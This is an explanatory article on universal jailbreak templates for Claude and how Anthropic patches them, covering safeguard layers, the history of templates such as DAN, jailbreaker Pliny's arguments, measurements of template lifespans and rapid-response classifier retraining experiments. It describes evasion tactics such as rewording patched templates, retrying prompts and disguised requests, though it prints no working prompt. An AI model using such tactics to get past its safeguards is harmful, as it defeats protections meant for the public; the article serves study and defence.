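# Universal jailbreak prompts for Claude and how Anthropic patches them after publication

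## What a universal jailbreak is and where a developer can fix one

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems that generate text in response to prompts, which the American company Anthropic has offered to the public since 2023. It helps with most requests but refuses some, such as those for nerve agent instructions or ransomware code. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Some jailbreakers test Claude at Anthropic's invitation, while others work on their own and publish their prompts. Anthropic responds to published prompts with patches, which are changes to its safeguards that stop the prompts from working.

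Many published jailbreaks are reusable templates into which a user can insert any request. People can copy a template without understanding why it works, so one person's discovery can be useful to many others. In February 2025, VentureBeat quoted Anthropic researchers who named "Do Anything Now" and "God-Mode" as examples and wrote that such jailbreaks effectively turn a model into a variant without safeguards. How long a template keeps working after publication depends on which safeguards it gets past and how quickly Anthropic can change them.

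### How Claude comes to refuse a request

Claude's refusals come partly from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the company first trains Claude on a large amount of text, then trains it further so that its behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. This safety training alters the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and gives it a strong tendency to refuse certain requests. That tendency can fail when a request arrives in an unusual form.

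Safety training alone has done badly against determined attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden output) was 86% with safety training alone and 4.4% once the researchers added safety classifiers. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks then known, so the 86% is close to a worst case for that model, not a rate for everyday misuse. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) reports that models have since grown more robust.

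A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones during the conversation. In the recent design, a check that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once for different kinds of harm, but the strictest cover only a few fields. On Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, the new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, work on building frontier AI models, and attempts to copy Claude's abilities into a competing model. When one of these classifiers is triggered in the Claude app, the request goes to a less capable Claude model and the user sees a notice. Software developers who reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's programming interface have the request blocked unless they set up a fallback model themselves. Outside the fields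 the classifiers cover, Claude depends much more on its training.

It also depends on the system prompt, the instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's conversation. Anthropic can add to these instructions during a chat. For instance, if a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, the system can insert text that steers Claude's answer, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Claude reads the system prompt as text, much like the user's message, so a jailbreak can compete with it.

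Account monitoring works more slowly. Anthropic runs a second set of classifiers over past conversations. These can be larger because no user is waiting for an answer. Anthropic also summarizes account activity, which may reveal patterns that no single request would show, and watches social media and hacker forums for signs of misuse. When it launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, partly to catch new jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, the successor released in September 2026, it lets eligible business customers opt out of retention.

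These layers are largely separate from the model. Fable 5 and a second release, Claude Mythos 5, have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of the safeguards, and Anthropic gives it only to vetted partners. A jailbreaker who completely defeats Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unblocks one specific behaviour and little else. Anthropic cares far more about universal jailbreaks because they would let the kind of serious attacker it expects keep asking questions without having to break the model again at each step. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this attacker as someone with a basic scientific education who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. That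 person would need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the most detailed classification of jailbreaks. Minor jailbreaks, the least severe, get a request past the classifiers but reach only material that was probably harmless. Anthropic deliberately blocks some of these requests as a safety margin. Narrow harmful jailbreaks elicit a specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic typically rates them as low to moderate in severity. Universal jailbreaks unblock an entire class of harmful behaviours.

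Anthropic's definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how broadly it must work. For its first classifier tests, Anthropic counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten of a fixed set of forbidden questions. The 2025 safeguards report required only a majority of questions within one domain. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), a help page through which outsiders can submit jailbreaks, defines them more loosely as techniques that "consistently bypass safety measures across multiple harmful queries". At the Fable 5 launch, the company used a stricter definition, which covers any prompt, script or harness (software that drives the model automatically) that lets a user work with the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

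A jailbreak that got Claude to answer every question about chemical weapons but none about hacking would count as universal under the 2025 report's test but not under the launch definition. So when a jailbreaker announces a universal jailbreak and Anthropic replies that none exists, both may be right by their own definitions. A draft rating scheme from July 2026, in which Anthropic scores breadth by degrees, seems more sensible on this point.

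The 2025 report treats universal jailbreaks as most concerning when they are "highly effective", meaning that they preserve the detail and correctness of the model's answers. Some jailbreaks get Claude to answer everything but make its answers worse, so a screenshot of Claude complying shows that a safeguard failed but not that the answer was good.

### Where a patch can go

Claude's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls or in its cloud partners' data centres, and users send their requests over the internet. If Anthropic changes the system on those servers, the change applies to every user's next request, and nobody has to install anything. Almost all the figures that follow come from Anthropic.

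The system prompt is the easiest thing to change, because it is text and editing it requires no training. In a case unrelated to jailbreaks, tests before the release of Fable 5 showed that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors. Anthropic dealt with most of the problem by rewriting the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat service. The new wording applies only to claude.ai, because companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts.

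Retraining a classifier takes longer but blocks more attacks. According to the 2025 report, it often takes 1 to 10 days. Anthropic could produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours, but deploying it sometimes took days more. The patch protects against the reported jailbreak and, if the training goes well, its close relatives, though only in the fields that the classifier covers. Some attacks expose a deeper weakness and require new kinds of defence, which can take weeks to months, according to the report. The draft rating scheme also allows for jailbreaks with no near-term fix.

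Retraining the model has the broadest effect, because the improvement is in the weights and applies to every subject and every product that uses the model. It is also slow. Anthropic left the training fix for the self-harm problem to "future releases", so that fix has to wait for a new model. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, twelve weeks later.

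Banning an account stops one user immediately, but the jailbreak template works just as well for everyone else. Identifying the user can also be difficult. When people use Claude through another company's product, that company decides whether to pass on user identifiers, which let Anthropic target individuals more precisely. Bans make sense against someone who is developing a new jailbreak or using one at scale, but they do little against a prompt that is already on social media.

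The remaining option is to withdraw the model, which stops every jailbreak, including undiscovered ones, but also ends all legitimate use. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, when the US government imposed export controls after learning of a reported jailbreak, and brought the model back on 1 July.

None of this guarantees that Claude will always resist. In 2025 Anthropic forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for its weapons safeguards would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often, so it was planning for short gaps in protection.

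A developer loses nearly all of these options when a model's weights can be downloaded. Whoever has the weights runs the model on their own computers and writes the system prompt. The developer has no account to ban, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. Only the safety training is built into the weights, and a skilled user can train it away. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies and the jailbreaks for them still work. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and its 2025 report treats their theft as a separate danger for this reason. A thief could remove the safeguards and offer the model to others, and Anthropic's remaining defence would be to find that service and get it shut down.

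### Missed attacks and false positives

A classifier patch can also block harmless requests. Put simply, a classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the system blocks any that score above a threshold the developer picks. The system therefore misses harmful requests that score below the threshold and blocks harmless ones that score above it, which are called false positives.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Claude receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless, and Anthropic can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier.

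| Threshold (invented example) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: blocks only what looks clearly harmful | 80 | 20 | about 500 |
| Low: blocks whatever looks doubtful | 95 | 5 | about 3,800 |

The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests but also blocks about 3,300 more harmless ones, or 220 for each additional harmful request stopped. Because harmful requests are so rare, most blocked requests are harmless under either setting, about six in seven with the high threshold and nearly 98% with the low one. Whether stopping one more harmful request justifies irritating 220 users depends on what that request would have led to. Many people would accept that tradeoff to block a request for a nerve agent recipe, but hardly anyone would accept it to block a question about picking a simple lock.

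The harmless columns are at least realistic in scale, since they correspond to the false-positive rates Anthropic reported for its classifiers of January 2026 (0.05%) and February 2025 (0.38%). The 0.38% was reported as an increase in refusals, and it was too small to be statistically significant in the sample. But these rates came from two different systems, and by Anthropic's account the newer one was also harder to jailbreak. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, while moving a threshold reduces one kind by increasing the other.

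The example makes the classifier look better than it is because it assumes that harmful requests arrive undisguised. A jailbreak disguises a request so that the classifier gives it a low score. Anyone with a universal jailbreak might get all 100 harmful requests through under either setting, and the developer then has to retrain the classifier to recognise the disguise. Retraining can itself create false positives. When Anthropic tested its rapid retraining method in 2025, the share of blocked questions in a set of advanced but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The company thought that adding more harmless examples to the training data would probably fix this.

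Anthropic has found it quicker to block too much than to block precisely. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked so that it could release the model sooner, then took several weeks to rewrite the classifier's rules and retrain it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests. With Fable 5.1, false positives on cybersecurity fell by 60%, partly because Anthropic changed its policy and now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it had largely blocked before.

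## Templates published for anyone to copy, 2022 to 2025

The practice of publishing jailbreak templates developed among ChatGPT users after OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to play a character named DAN ("Do Anything Now"), to whom OpenAI's rules supposedly did not apply. In that role, ChatGPT offered opinions on Hitler and named President Kennedy's killers. Other users copied the prompt and posted ChatGPT's responses.

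Some users found within days that the original DAN prompt no longer worked, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023). They reworded it until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, written by another user, went viral in February 2023. The users suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes, but OpenAI declined to comment. Its chief technology officer had said in December 2022 that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week, so an update made for another reason might have broken the prompt. Episodes like this one can give the impression that published templates quickly stop working.

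JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let people upload templates and vote on whether they worked. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) examined 188 archived copies of the site for *JailbreaksOverTime* and found 76 distinct templates that a user could send as a single message.

### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who has also used the name Pliny the Prompter, is known for breaking new models soon after their release. When OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, he posted a jailbreak template for it on X about four hours later. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT*, from the same month, he called the Claude Opus jailbreak his favourite, partly because it was so universal. He counted Haiku, a smaller Claude model, among the easiest to break. In June 2026 he claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5,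 and a month later he withheld a technique instead of publishing it.

Many of his techniques are in a public repository called L1B3RT4S. One Inc put his Discord community at over 20,000 members in a short online profile from 2026.

He told VentureBeat that he did this partly because he intensely disliked being told he couldn't do something, and a new jailbreak felt like a victory over the company's researchers and resources. He also wanted to show people what current models could do and convince them that guardrails were mostly futile. He thought removing guardrails would serve freedom of information and make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. He earned money from contract work that included some red-teaming. The notes to Latent Space's December 2025 podcast interview, *Jailbreaking AGI*, describe him as a leader of a group of 28 hackers devoted to "radical transparency"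 and mention that he turned down Anthropic's challenge to jailbreakers.

VentureBeat asked him about people who consider jailbreaking dangerous or unethical, but quoted none of them. He answered that responsible red-teaming offers the best chance of finding and patching harmful flaws before they get out of control. Anthropic's researchers made something like the opposing case in February 2025, though not in reply to him. According to VentureBeat, they wrote that universal jailbreaks could let non-experts carry out complex scientific processes they otherwise couldn't.

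Pliny's defence is a good argument for finding a jailbreak and telling the developer, but a weaker one for posting a working template on X, because anyone who wants to misuse the template gets it on the same day as the people who have to patch the model against it. His reasons also conflict, because if public jailbreaks help developers patch their models, guardrails are not as futile as he says.

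He doubted that the patches were very effective, telling VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. When someone told him a prompt had stopped working, he said, he could get it working again by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. Yet the same article describes his GPT-4o template as one that anybody could copy and paste until OpenAI patched it. Both accounts could be accurate if the patch blocked the exact text but not lightly edited versions, since the template would then fail for people who copied it but still work for its author after small changes. Anyone giving a figure for how long a template lasts has to specify whether they mean the exact text or the idea behind it.

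### HiddenLayer's template for all major models

On 24 April 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced a jailbreak technique based partly on role-play. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) wrote that a single prompt could get forbidden output about weapons, mass violence and self-harm from all the major frontier models. Five days later, the company's second article, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), changed "all" to "nearly all" and listed the models, including Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7.

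Sestito gives no success rate for Claude or any other model. Sestito also does not say how many requests HiddenLayer tried or whether anyone checked the answers for accuracy, and does not mention the company withholding anything. McCauley and colleagues described their own post as giving technical details of the technique and how they developed it. Tangermann then brought the claim to a wider public in *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*, an article in the magazine Futurism that relied on HiddenLayer's write-up and included no independent test.

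HiddenLayer's Sestito expected the template to keep working because the flaw it exploited lay deep in the models' training data and would be extremely difficult to patch. Sestito argued that retraining a model against this one trick would make it vulnerable to others and might make it worse at legitimate tasks, and that filtering the training data had proved infeasible for other unwanted behaviour. Sestito recommended external monitoring, such as HiddenLayer's own product.

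This argument leaves out the developer's own classifiers, which do much the same job as an external monitor. Anthropic had publicly demonstrated such classifiers two months earlier, and it can often retrain one within days. Sestito may well be right that safety training is hard to repair but wrong about how long the template would keep working in a field that a classifier covers. HiddenLayer also makes money when customers believe that developers can't fix the problem themselves, which is a reason for someone without a financial interest to repeat the test.

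### How long the templates lasted

The most useful measurements concern ChatGPT in 2023. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Among these, 803 user accounts had shared 1,405 jailbreak prompts. Nearly four in five of those accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days.

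The researchers sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 groups by how similar their wording was. About nine in ten groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these small groups circulated for 42 days on average. The larger groups circulated for 208 days on average and spread across seven sources. The group around the original DAN prompt circulated from January to October 2023.

Those figures measure how long people kept posting versions of a prompt. That can differ a lot from how long it worked, because people may keep sharing a prompt after it stops working or lose interest while it still works. Some Discord users asked others not to share their prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection, evidently believing that publicity would make a prompt stop working sooner.

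To test whether the prompts worked, Shen and colleagues ran 55 of them, drawn from the 11 largest groups, on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policy disallowed, repeating each question five times with every prompt.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no template | Average success with a template | Success of the best template |
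|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first column is high because the questions included topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 often answered even without a template. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of direct questions and 51.7% of those wrapped in a template.

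The templates were almost as effective in June as in March, but most of them failed on the November version. Asking a question directly then worked better than pasting in a well-known template. With some templates, the November version refused even to work out 1 + 1, so it was apparently reacting to the template rather than the request. Shen and colleagues suspected a safeguard that OpenAI had not disclosed. Small changes in wording easily got around it, raising the best template's success from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. A few templates from smaller groups, which may have attracted less attention, still succeeded more than 80% of the time without rewording.

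Many templates therefore worked on GPT-3.5 for months. Their exact wording stopped working at about the same time, but the ideas behind them continued to work. This is hard to reconcile with the reports that DAN stopped working within days. The consumer app may have changed more often than the dated versions that Shen and colleagues tested, or the early reports may have come from people who tried once or twice and gave up.

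Results from Piet and colleagues also suggest that jailbreaks changed slowly. They trained a detector on jailbreaks from the first month of their 2023 data and ran it on the following nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, so the later jailbreaks still looked much like the early ones. The data probably exaggerate the resemblance, because about 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were random draws from the 76 JailbreakChat templates, weighted by votes, so the same texts kept recurring.

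The closest early test of these templates on Claude is in *Jailbroken* (2023), which tried 30 jailbreak methods on Claude v1.3, a model Anthropic has since replaced. Four of the methods were templates from JailbreakChat. At least one of the four never succeeded, although the study's strongest methods worked on almost every harmful prompt. Many of JailbreakChat's templates were written for ChatGPT, so a Claude user who tried one in 2023 and got a refusal could easily have credited Anthropic with patching a template that had never worked on Claude.

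Later evidence makes old templates look weak but doesn't show when they became weak. VentureBeat reported that "God-Mode" was not among the successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers in the bug bounty Anthropic ran before February 2025, but its absence doesn't show how many participants tried it. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares four kinds of attack. Fixed templates did worst against both models, and attacks that adapted to the model's replies did best, at 8.5% on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. The researchers did not run fixed templates on the next release, Fable 5.1.

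The belief that Claude templates stop working quickly rests on anecdote, as does Pliny's claim that his never stop working entirely. A dated series of tests running the same published template on successive Claude models would settle the question, but none has turned up.

### Other reasons a template seems dead

Even a careful user may think a template has been patched when it stopped working for another reason, such as the developer replacing the model. *JailMeter* (2026) reports tests of 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, in which success rates were mostly lower on the newer models. General improvements in safety training can therefore stop a template from working even if nobody at the company has seen it. However, larger models can be more susceptible because they follow elaborate prompts better.

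A new model can also differ from the old one by chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that had the same training data and safety training, and differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Out of 91 templates, the one that worked best on the first model was also the best on the second in only 27% of pairs. When the models shared the same initial training and differed only in the order of the safety training examples, the figure was 67%.

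But a template that is no longer the most effective can still work. The jailbreak prompts that did best on one model succeeded only about 7% less often on a model from another run. Chance differences between models might therefore explain why a favourite template drops in rank, but probably not why it fails completely. These models had at most a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so results for Claude could be quite different.

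Even a single model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it on the next, because language models choose their words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs 7.8% of the time on the least random setting and 19.4% on a more random one. A single test agreed with the verdict from repeated tests 92.5% of the time. The models tested were fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

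The problem is worse for a template that works only some of the time. If a template succeeds in 30% of attempts and the attempts are independent, a user who tries it three times will see only refusals about a third of the time, and may well report that the developer has patched it. Another user who tries it ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. Pliny has remarked that a few retries can make a dead prompt work again, as one would expect if some of those prompts had never been patched.

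Finally, the original success may not have been real. *JailMeter* describes answers in which a model sounds as if it is complying but never provides what the user asked for. Shen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any answer that only described the subject, so an explanation of what a botnet is did not count as instructions for building one. People who post screenshots rarely apply such a test. If the first user mistakes an answer that only sounds compliant for a jailbreak and the next user looks more closely, the template will seem to have suddenly stopped working, even though the developer changed nothing.

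## Experiments on patching a jailbreak from a few examples

A developer needs an example of a jailbreak to patch it. When someone posts a template on X or Reddit, the developer gets the exact text, often with screenshots that show which model it worked on, and doesn't have to search for it among millions of ordinary conversations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that it is unsafe to post powerful ones before they are patched. A private report would help the developer just as much, as long as someone at the company reads it.

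Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after the developer has seen only a few examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), some of whom worked at Anthropic, ran the founding experiment on such methods in *Rapid Response*. They wrote that no defence had yet withstood every attack and that outsiders had broken some of the best within hours of release. They suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly instead of trying to build a defence that never fails.

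### From a posted prompt to a patch

Researchers describe much the same steps for patching a jailbreak. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the process in commercial use. It concerns Sangfor, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety classifier to businesses and employs some of the paper's researchers.

The developer first saves the full text of the prompt and notes the model and the app, since a jailbreak that works in one app may fail in another with a different system prompt. Sangfor's staff write a description of each new technique and attach at least 30 examples, which they find in customer feedback, internal tests, research papers and security forums.

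Next, the developer runs the prompt to check that it produces forbidden output, because a screenshot cannot prove that it does. The developer then tries the same template with other forbidden requests to see whether the jailbreak is universal. Piet and colleagues automated this test with a system that separates the template from the request, inserts ten other harmful requests in turn, and counts the template as universal if the answers cover at least five different categories of harm. If the model keeps answering the original request or refuses the new ones, the jailbreak is probably narrow or weak.

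A single example is too little to train on, so the developer has another language model write many variants. Peng and colleagues asked for 1,000 per attack strategy, each in the style of the original but with a different harmful request. Some were useless because the request was no longer harmful. Sangfor uses a second model to check every variant and sends the bad ones back for rewriting. It also generates harmless prompts in the same style, so that the classifier does not learn to block everyone who writes that way.

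The developer then retrains the classifier on the variants together with harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues used about 5,000 or 6,000 jailbreaks and variants and an equal number of harmless prompts, and adjusted only a small part of the classifier's weights. Sangfor starts from the same base model every time and trains it on the data saved from all its patches. This takes more computing, but the classifier is less likely to stop detecting older jailbreaks, and the company can discard a bad patch without affecting the next one.

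Before deployment, the developer runs the new classifier on harmless traffic and on older jailbreaks. Sangfor scores its classifier from 0 to 100 and deducts points for missed attacks and false positives. A new version must score at least 95 on the new threat and may lose no more than five points on any earlier one. If it falls short, the system trains it further or generates new data, and a person takes over if it fails a second time.

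Finally, the new classifier replaces the old one on the company's servers. From then on, the original template will probably fail, and some people who try it will start editing it.

### One example of each strategy

Peng and colleagues built a benchmark from six published kinds of attack, including encoded requests, very long prompts and conversations that approach a forbidden subject gradually. They showed each defence one or more successful jailbreaks of each kind and measured how often further attempts succeeded. The training examples and the tests used different sets of 100 harmful requests, so a classifier could not do well just by memorising the requests.

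The target models were GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, all now old. Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, checked each user prompt before the model received it. The researchers compared five ways of using the examples and their variants.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Llama Guard 2 trains on the jailbreaks and variants | Largest fall in attack success, including on altered attacks |
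| Text patterns | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes search patterns that match the jailbreak's wording | Very good on the same kind of attack, much weaker on altered ones |
| Similarity of meaning | A simple statistical classifier compares numerical summaries of prompts | Also much weaker on altered attacks |
| Examples shown to the classifier | Llama Guard 2 reads the five most similar known jailbreaks with each prompt | Lost less on altered attacks than the text patterns did |
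| Added reminder | Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a safety reminder that the system appends to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, but gained little from more variants |

After one example of each strategy, the retrained classifier reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attempts with the same strategies and 93.6% for altered versions it had not seen. A jailbreak that worked half the time before the patch would then work about once in 500 attempts, or once in 31 if altered. These are averages over three models and six strategies, so a particular jailbreak could do much better or worse.

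Most of the benefit depended on the variants. When the researchers repeated the original examples to fill the training set, familiar and altered attacks together still succeeded 12% of the time. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the figure was about 1.3%. Attack success fell by about another 40% when the strongest model wrote the variants instead of the weakest, although the improvement from one model to the next was uneven. A developer with plenty of computing power can therefore get more protection from a single published template than a small company can.

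All five defences made the system refuse harmless prompts more often, as measured on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The increase was smallest for the retrained classifier, partly because the researchers set its threshold to keep refusals on the training data at their previous level. They also suspected that the classifier, Llama Guard 2, had never been trained on WildChat before and was adapting to it.

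WildChat was an easy test of whether the patch would block harmless prompts. The dataset had been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so it probably included few of the borderline questions that classifiers tend to block by mistake. Anthropic's own retraining test used advanced biology questions and did produce more false positives. A patch that rarely blocks everyday conversations can still block legitimate questions from biologists.

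The experiment also started from jailbreaks that the developer already had. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer afterwards, though not in time to stop it. Their approach therefore suits dangers that take many answers to develop, such as the weapons projects Anthropic worries about, which last weeks or months. It offers less protection when one answer can do serious damage, because that answer may be the developer's first example.

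### Keeping a classifier up to date

A classifier trained on every known jailbreak still gets worse as new ones appear. Piet and colleagues saw this in ten months of prompts from 2023, which included 19,650 harmless ones. The classifier they trained on the first month and did not retrain caught 95.8% of jailbreaks overall, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

The researchers then retrained the classifier every week using its own labels. The classifier labelled new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless, and these were added to its training data without correction. This raised the share of jailbreaks it caught to 99.7%, the same as when the researchers supplied the correct labels. Monthly retraining did as well in the final month of data.

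The classifier could correct itself by training on its own guesses because the jailbreaks in the data changed slowly and many were repeats. When the researchers provided correct labels for only the first week instead of the first month, this self-training caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% for training on correct labels throughout.

The self-trained classifier did badly on entirely new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from their data. Of the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught 10% of one kind and 14% of the other. The automated test with ten other requests caught 51% and 79%, because its result depends on what a prompt makes a model do rather than on how the prompt is worded. But its false-positive rate was about 1%, or about 10,000 mistakes per million harmless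 requests. The researchers suggest using it to flag possible new jailbreaks for human analysts, who can add them to the training data.

Later researchers tried to detect unfamiliar attacks automatically. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on 100 harmful prompts in plain language, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same prompts in three ways, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%. Their own classifier flags any prompt that looks unlike its training data and then trains on it. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, while Llama Guard needed four.

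That approach only works if the attack looks strange. Ming and colleagues tested *AdaptiveGuard* on misinformation in ordinary wording and found that it never reacted to the prompts and so never learned from them. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a more modest tool that relies on an existing classifier to block individual prompts. It alerts the developer when the incoming jailbreaks as a group have changed enough that the developer should retrain or recalibrate.

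Sangfor has used its system on live traffic since April 2026. A patch takes 16 hours, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round of training, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. People spend about two of those hours confirming the threat and preparing the examples. Writing the training data takes about five hours, checking it takes three, and training the classifier takes six. The new version still has to pass a release review.

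In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats, some of which were new harmful subjects, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. It failed on an attack in a language with little training data, in which the models that write the variants were also weak. The system handles only single prompts and single exchanges, so it does not cover jailbreaks spread over a long conversation. A person at the company still confirms each threat before retraining begins, partly to prevent attackers from feeding the system misleading examples.

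One of the patches also helped ordinary users by reducing false positives. Sangfor's original classifier caught 97% of harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, apparently because it treated role-play as a sign of harm. After training on both harmful and harmless role-play prompts, it caught 98% of the harmful ones and blocked less than 2% of the harmless ones. These results come from Sangfor's own traffic, and the company sells the product, but the classifier also did well on jailbreaks that the researchers reproduced from other published work.

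### Why rewording revives a patched template

A classifier learns to recognise text that resembles its training examples. If it was trained on only one version of a template, it may rely on a character's name or a stock phrase, and a user who changes these can get a low score again. Training on variants helps the classifier recognise more wordings, but never all of them. The model behind the classifier hasn't changed, so if a reworded template gets past the classifier, the model is as easy to jailbreak as it was on the day of the original post.

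In *Rapid Response*, the text patterns were among the best defences against new attempts of a familiar kind but lost much of their effect when the attack changed. Even the retrained classifier let through altered attacks about 16 times as often as familiar ones, relative to each kind's success rate before the patch.

Patches also do little against unrelated jailbreaks. Sangfor's original classifier scored 58 on requests disguised in mathematical notation. After five patches for other threats it scored 69, and a sixth, aimed at this disguise, brought it to 97. A developer who has patched dozens of templates may therefore be almost as vulnerable to a new kind of jailbreak as before.

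The template's author can edit a sentence and try again in about a minute, while even an automated patch takes most of a day. The author also learns from each refusal that the latest wording failed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapt to the defence they face. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads on a user's behalf. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

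Many such low figures come from tests with a fixed list of known attacks. These attacks worked on some earlier model, and the defence may have trained on similar ones. A real attacker looks for attacks the defence has not learned to block. Nasr and colleagues also found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

However, the 90% figure is weak evidence of how hard the attacks were to find. Nasr and colleagues gave themselves plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail at all. They still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which would include most attempts that use a template pasted from social media.

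The defences also stayed the same while the researchers attacked them. A developer who patches quickly would change the classifier after each successful attack they noticed, but neither study tested repeated patching against continuing attacks. The altered attacks in *Rapid Response* came from a prepared list, so they were not adapted to the patched classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might find ways to exploit it. The 93.6% reduction therefore probably overstates how well patching would work against a jailbreaker who keeps trying after the patch.

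### Which results apply to Claude

None of these experiments measured a patch on Claude. *Rapid Response* used Claude only to write the search patterns and reminders for two of the defences. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke did not include the classifiers Anthropic has deployed, so the 90% figure does not estimate how often those classifiers would fail.

The patching procedure should work for Claude because Anthropic has the three things it requires: an example of the jailbreak, a model that can write variants, and a classifier that Anthropic can replace. Anthropic can already retrain a classifier faster than Sangfor, but deployment has sometimes taken days more, so faster retraining alone would not help much. Anthropic's June 2026 patch is better evidence than any of these experiments of how long patching takes on a current Claude model.

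The weakness to rewording probably applies to Claude too, since its classifiers also learn from examples, but it may be less severe. The classifier in *Rapid Response* read only the user's prompt, whereas Anthropic's deployed classifiers also check Claude's answers. Differently worded requests can produce much the same forbidden answer, so a classifier that reads answers may catch a request that was reworded to get past the prompt check. The experiments with prompt classifiers don't measure how much this helps.

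Even the encouraging results are of limited use outside the few fields that Anthropic's strictest classifiers cover. For example, if a template makes Claude write abusive messages, Anthropic may have no classifier that it could retrain to block them.

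## The public challenge to Claude's classifiers in February 2025

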